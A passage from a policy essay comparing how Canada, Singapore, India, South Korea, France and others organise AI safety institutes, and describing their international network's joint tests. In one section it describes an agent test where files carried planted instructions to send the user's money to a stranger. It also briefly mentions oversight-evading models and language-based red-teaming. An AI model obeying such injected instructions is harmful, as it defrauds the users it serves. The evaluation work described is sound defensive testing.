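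Tenure is the strongest protection where it exists. A tenured American professor can normally lose her job only for serious misconduct or incompetence, or in a financial emergency. The 1988 act largely ended this kind of security for new British academics, whom universities can make redundant. Junior researchers have little such security in either country. If the Turing researcher on a 12-month contract writes an awkward paper, the institute can let the contract run out without having to dismiss her.

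None of these protections provides money or access. An academic may be free to criticise OpenAI and still need its credits to finish an experiment, or a grant from it to keep her students. An endowed chair is a safer form of company money than a grant renewed every year, because the company cannot easily take the endowment back but can stop the grant when it dislikes a paper. Neil Lawrence, a witness at the Lords hearing in 2023, held an endowed chair as the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, which left him free to publish what he liked.

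Government scientists have some protections of their own. The Civil Service Code requires them to set out the facts truthfully, and an AISI researcher whose managers told her to falsify a result could complain to the independent Civil Service Commission. But she could not publish the true result herself, and if it concerned national security, the Official Secrets Act might stop her even after she resigned. An academic who tested the same model under a confidentiality agreement with its developer would not be free to publish either, whatever her university's rules on academic freedom.

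## Institutes that combine government direction with university research

AISI's researchers work for the government and follow its list of risks, while university researchers usually do neither. Several countries have built institutes that combine the two arrangements. A government can assign a subject to a scientist who stays at her university, or it can fund safety research and let academics decide what to study.

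### Canada's two streams

The Canadian government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for the first five years, or C$10 million a year, about a tenth of AISI's budget. An office in the industry ministry coordinates policy and deals with other governments, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the minister. The institute's research runs in two streams.

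Academics direct the first stream. CIFAR, a Canadian research funder, gives out the grants, and researchers propose their own projects and stay at their universities. In 2025 it spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The whole programme is worth C$27 million. One project concerns AI-generated material in the justice system, and another concerns bias against speakers of a minority dialect, which AISI would probably now consider outside its focus. The programme's co-directors said they would start with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

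The government directs the second stream through the National Research Council, a federal research agency. It reserves this stream for its own priorities, such as cybersecurity, and for work with foreign institutes, according to *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024). The ministry's briefing reports 13 projects so far, on subjects including deepfakes, robots and the risks of AI agents.

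This division avoids one of the Alan Turing Institute's problems. Ministers can take urgent questions to the Council without interrupting professors' projects, and professors can study topics such as dialects whether or not ministers are interested. But C$10 million a year is a small budget to divide between two streams.

Canada's access to models is limited. In April 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the institute now had all of OpenAI's "protocols" (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The word suggests internal rules, and reading those is different from testing models. When Anthropic let more organisations use Mythos that June, the Canadian body Solomon named was the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Reevely and Osman, *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, 2026). The institute also has an agreement with Cohere,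 a Canadian developer.

The Canadian government wants its institute to do more testing. Its national strategy of June 2026 includes another C$50 million for the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations" of models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. In October, Canada renewed a partnership with the UK that combines Canadian research with British testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says the two countries will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges. Sensitive reports will go through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

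Canada can therefore learn about some new models without testing them itself. But this depends on AISI's own access. When American officials interrupted that access in September 2026, AISI presumably had less to share with its partners.

### Universities in Singapore and India

In May 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, designated an existing university centre as the country's AI Safety Institute. IMDA had appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up the centre, called the Digital Trust Centre, in 2022. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it S$50 million. Its planned work included privacy protection and safe data sharing, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*.

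A university hosts the Singapore AI Safety Institute, but the institute does the work of a government body. It lists developing policies and working with foreign agencies alongside its technical research, and it runs the country's AI testing in partnership with IMDA. Few university departments write policy for a government. Being on a campus may still help the institute recruit academics who would not want to join a ministry.

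Much of Singapore's testing concerns languages. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that participants in a "red-teaming" challenge, who deliberately tried to make AI models misbehave, succeeded more often in the region's languages than in English. A developer in California might not notice this weakness, but it matters to a bank in Singapore whose customers write in Malay or Chinese. Singapore can do useful work without early access to models, because anyone with access to a released model can test for this weakness.

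India set up its institute as a hub with universities, research bodies and other partners as "spokes". The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, which announced the institute in January 2025. Partners apply to run "cells" of the institute. In its call for partners, IndiaAI says the hub will divide the work among them according to their expertise and the areas they offered to work on.

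An Indian professor in one of these cells therefore has less freedom than a Canadian professor with a CIFAR grant. She can say what she would like to study, but the hub assigns her the work and can change it as the government's needs change. This arrangement lets the government use specialists from across the country without hiring them, though it still needs people at the hub who can tell good work from bad.

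India may also have wanted to avoid anything that looked like a regulator. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) published before the institute existed, many Indian sceptics saw AI safety institutes as rule-making bodies and feared more bureaucracy. A network of universities is less threatening to companies, but India's has been slow to produce results. More than a year after the announcement, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described tools and frameworks as under development.

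### Public laboratories in South Korea and France

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory, so its researchers work for neither a ministry nor a university. Their work is closer in subject to AISI's than to the Canadian academics'. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* starts its list of national risks with models that could help make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight.

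South Korea's first government safety evaluation was less ambitious. In December 2025 the science ministry announced that a model from the Korean company Kakao had scored higher on various safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models came out in mid-2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Kakao's model would do against newer ones. The evaluation still gave the testers useful practice.

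ETRI also builds large AI models, and has been training one with around 100 billion parameters in a joint project with the company NC AI. Engineers who have trained a model of that size probably know more about how such models go wrong. But the Korean institute, which ETRI hosts, may one day have to report that ETRI's model is unsafe, or that a competitor's is safer. An outside body could test ETRI's models instead to avoid this conflict of interest.

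France coordinates four existing bodies instead of creating a new organisation. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which the government announced in January 2025, brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer the work, while researchers keep their existing employers.

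This gave France security experts, computer scientists and testing engineers from the start, but when INESIA needs people for an urgent test, it has to ask organisations with other work to do. INESIA's advice to other evaluators, summarised in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), would suit a body in this position. INESIA recommends first deciding which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something.

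### Japan, Australia and China

Japan's institute, which many ministries share, planned in 2024 to do no research of its own. By February 2025 it was helping to lead an international test of AI models in ten languages and had run its own tests for it. Australia took part before it had an institute. It borrowed researchers from Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The government announced an institute in November 2025.

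China's counterpart is further from the state, at least formally. The China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its main role so far has been to represent Chinese experts abroad. It has government support, and one member, a research academy, belongs to the industry ministry, but the association is not a government laboratory with its own staff to test models. The government has less need of an institute to influence developers because Chinese regulators already require companies to register many public chatbots and assess their safety.

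| Country | Who sets the questions | Where the researchers work | Models they are known to have used or tested | Work by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Academics in one stream, government in the other | Universities and the National Research Council | None before release, though it has an agreement with Cohere | 25 early projects and guidance on reporting test results |
| Singapore | The institute, with IMDA | A university centre | Mainly released models | Leading roles in three international tests |
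| India | The hub | Universities and other partners | None announced | Tools under development |
| South Korea | The institute, within national priorities | A public laboratory | Kakao's model and those in international tests | A published evaluation |
| France | The prime minister's office and economy ministry | Four existing public bodies | Those in international tests | New test tasks and advice for evaluators |
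| Japan | Several ministries | A government agency | Those in international tests | Joint leadership of a multilingual test |
| Australia | The industry department | The department and the national science agency | Those in international tests | Its own tests in Mandarin and of hacking ability |
| China | The member institutions | The member institutions | Some members build their own | Mainly international representation |

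### Why countries choose a mixed design

The main reason is probably that most countries have no frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all let the US center test models before launch, according to Money Today (2026). All five are American or American-owned, and a Canadian minister has much less influence over them than an American president does.

The model that OpenAI restricted in June 2026 was at first available only in the United States. Until the public release about two weeks later, a foreign institute could not have tested it even as an ordinary customer. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off some of its models altogether because it could not reliably keep foreign nationals from using them. A small country that spent AISI's budget on preparing for early access might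 never get that access.

Canada already had Mila, Vector and Amii, so it could pay for more safety research without persuading professors to become civil servants. A new laboratory would have competed with these institutes for the same researchers. The institutes also deal with developers themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic promised each of the three $1 million worth of support, mostly as access to Claude, as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Anthropic commits $10M worth of Claude to Canadian research centres*.

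Some governments also care more about getting people to use AI than about extreme risks. The Canadian ministry argues in its briefing that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it. The Digital Trust Centre's stated aims include growing Singapore's "trust technology industry". For these purposes, testing whether a chatbot gives safe answers in Malay is more useful than testing whether it can help design a nerve agent.

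A country with a mixed design gives up some speed and control. Canada's academics do not have to drop their projects when a dangerous model appears, and INESIA cannot simply order its members' staff to change jobs. The bigger loss is knowledge about new models. If most countries specialise in languages or adoption, they depend on AISI and the US center to test models for weapons and loss-of-control risks. This division of labour was reasonable while both published their findings, but it is less so now that the American center apparently publishes little about the leading American models.

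Canada seems to want a better arrangement. Solomon said in September 2026 that he had talked to other governments about creating an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A group of countries might get access that none of them could get alone, especially if together they are a large market. But companies would still have to agree to give access, or the members would have to pass laws requiring it.

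### The international network

Ten governments cooperate through a network that first met in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. India and China are not members.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Governments can agree on how to test AI even when they disagree about how dangerous it is. Members also have national interests. NIST (2026) said in February that the US center would use the network's discussions to promote good measurement and "advocate for U.S. interests."

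The network's first guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), shows how much the members could agree on. It covers automatically graded tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the difficulties of testing AI agents, and uplift studies, and it does not explain how to interpret results. AISI relies on several of these harder methods to judge whether a new model is dangerous, so the guidance is more useful to a company choosing a chatbot than to a government concerned about weapons.

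#### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The second covered hacking and safety in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's part worked. The institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked the agent to do harm. In others, the user made an innocent request, such as reading a file, but the file contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it followed that instruction. It also failed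 if it refused the innocent request, because an agent that refuses everything is not useful, even though it is safe.

Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. The models' grades differed from the human graders' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. The models did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute without speakers of these languages could easily have trusted the wrong results.

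The work therefore needed local knowledge from many countries. France contributed 13 fraud tasks from an existing collection, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran the main tests on its own software and led the analysis. Because everyone's results came from the same setup, the institutes could compare languages without differences in software affecting the comparison.

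Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, object that such arrangements let many countries take part but leave a few in control. They reviewed each member's role in all three joint tests and found that the institutes leading a test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada had no recorded role in running a model in any test, although both translated material and analysed results. Kenya's tasks in the third test reflected its own concerns, but they were scored using the leaders' methods.

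Canada is a rich country, so its position suggests that money is not the whole explanation. It may have preferred to contribute languages and leave the computing to others. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle this from the published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. Direct access is a reasonable request, especially for models anyone can download, because it would let Kenya repeat a test when a new version comes out. Giving all ten members a part to lead would be harder to organise and might make the results less comparable.

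These tests also suggest that official testing can happen outside a ministry. Only the British and Singaporean institutes had a leading role in all three, and Singapore's is a university centre. Once its government gave it a mandate, money and a place in the network, it could do work that AISI does with civil servants. However, the test of fraud and leaks did not require classified knowledge, so it does not prove that the same centre could test whether models help with biological weapons.

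### The International AI Safety Report

Governments and academics divide the work differently for the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley summit, and academics write it under Yoshua Bengio's leadership. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well available safeguards work, but it does not recommend particular policies. Bengio had input from 96 researchers and government officials for the first full edition in January 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025).

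About 30 countries, including India and China, nominated members of the AI report's advisory panel. The members could comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. The AI report's method is faster and gives diplomats less chance to weaken unwelcome findings, but governments can also ignore the report more easily because they never approved it.

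AISI provides the secretariat and helps to publicise the report. In May 2026, AISI and a Korean research institute organised a presentation of the second edition in Seoul, which the British Embassy hosted, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). This role gives the UK some influence, though less than if British officials wrote the report. Academics are well suited to writing it because ministers are more likely to trust academics than another government's staff. The report has also affected AISI's mandate, or at least helped to defend it. Peter Kyle cited it in 2025 when he kept loss of control on AISI's list.

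The report relies mainly on published evidence, which limits how current it can be. An edition published in February cannot cover a model released in April, so a minister who has to make a decision about that model needs AISI's tests instead. The report also cannot summarise government tests that stay secret.
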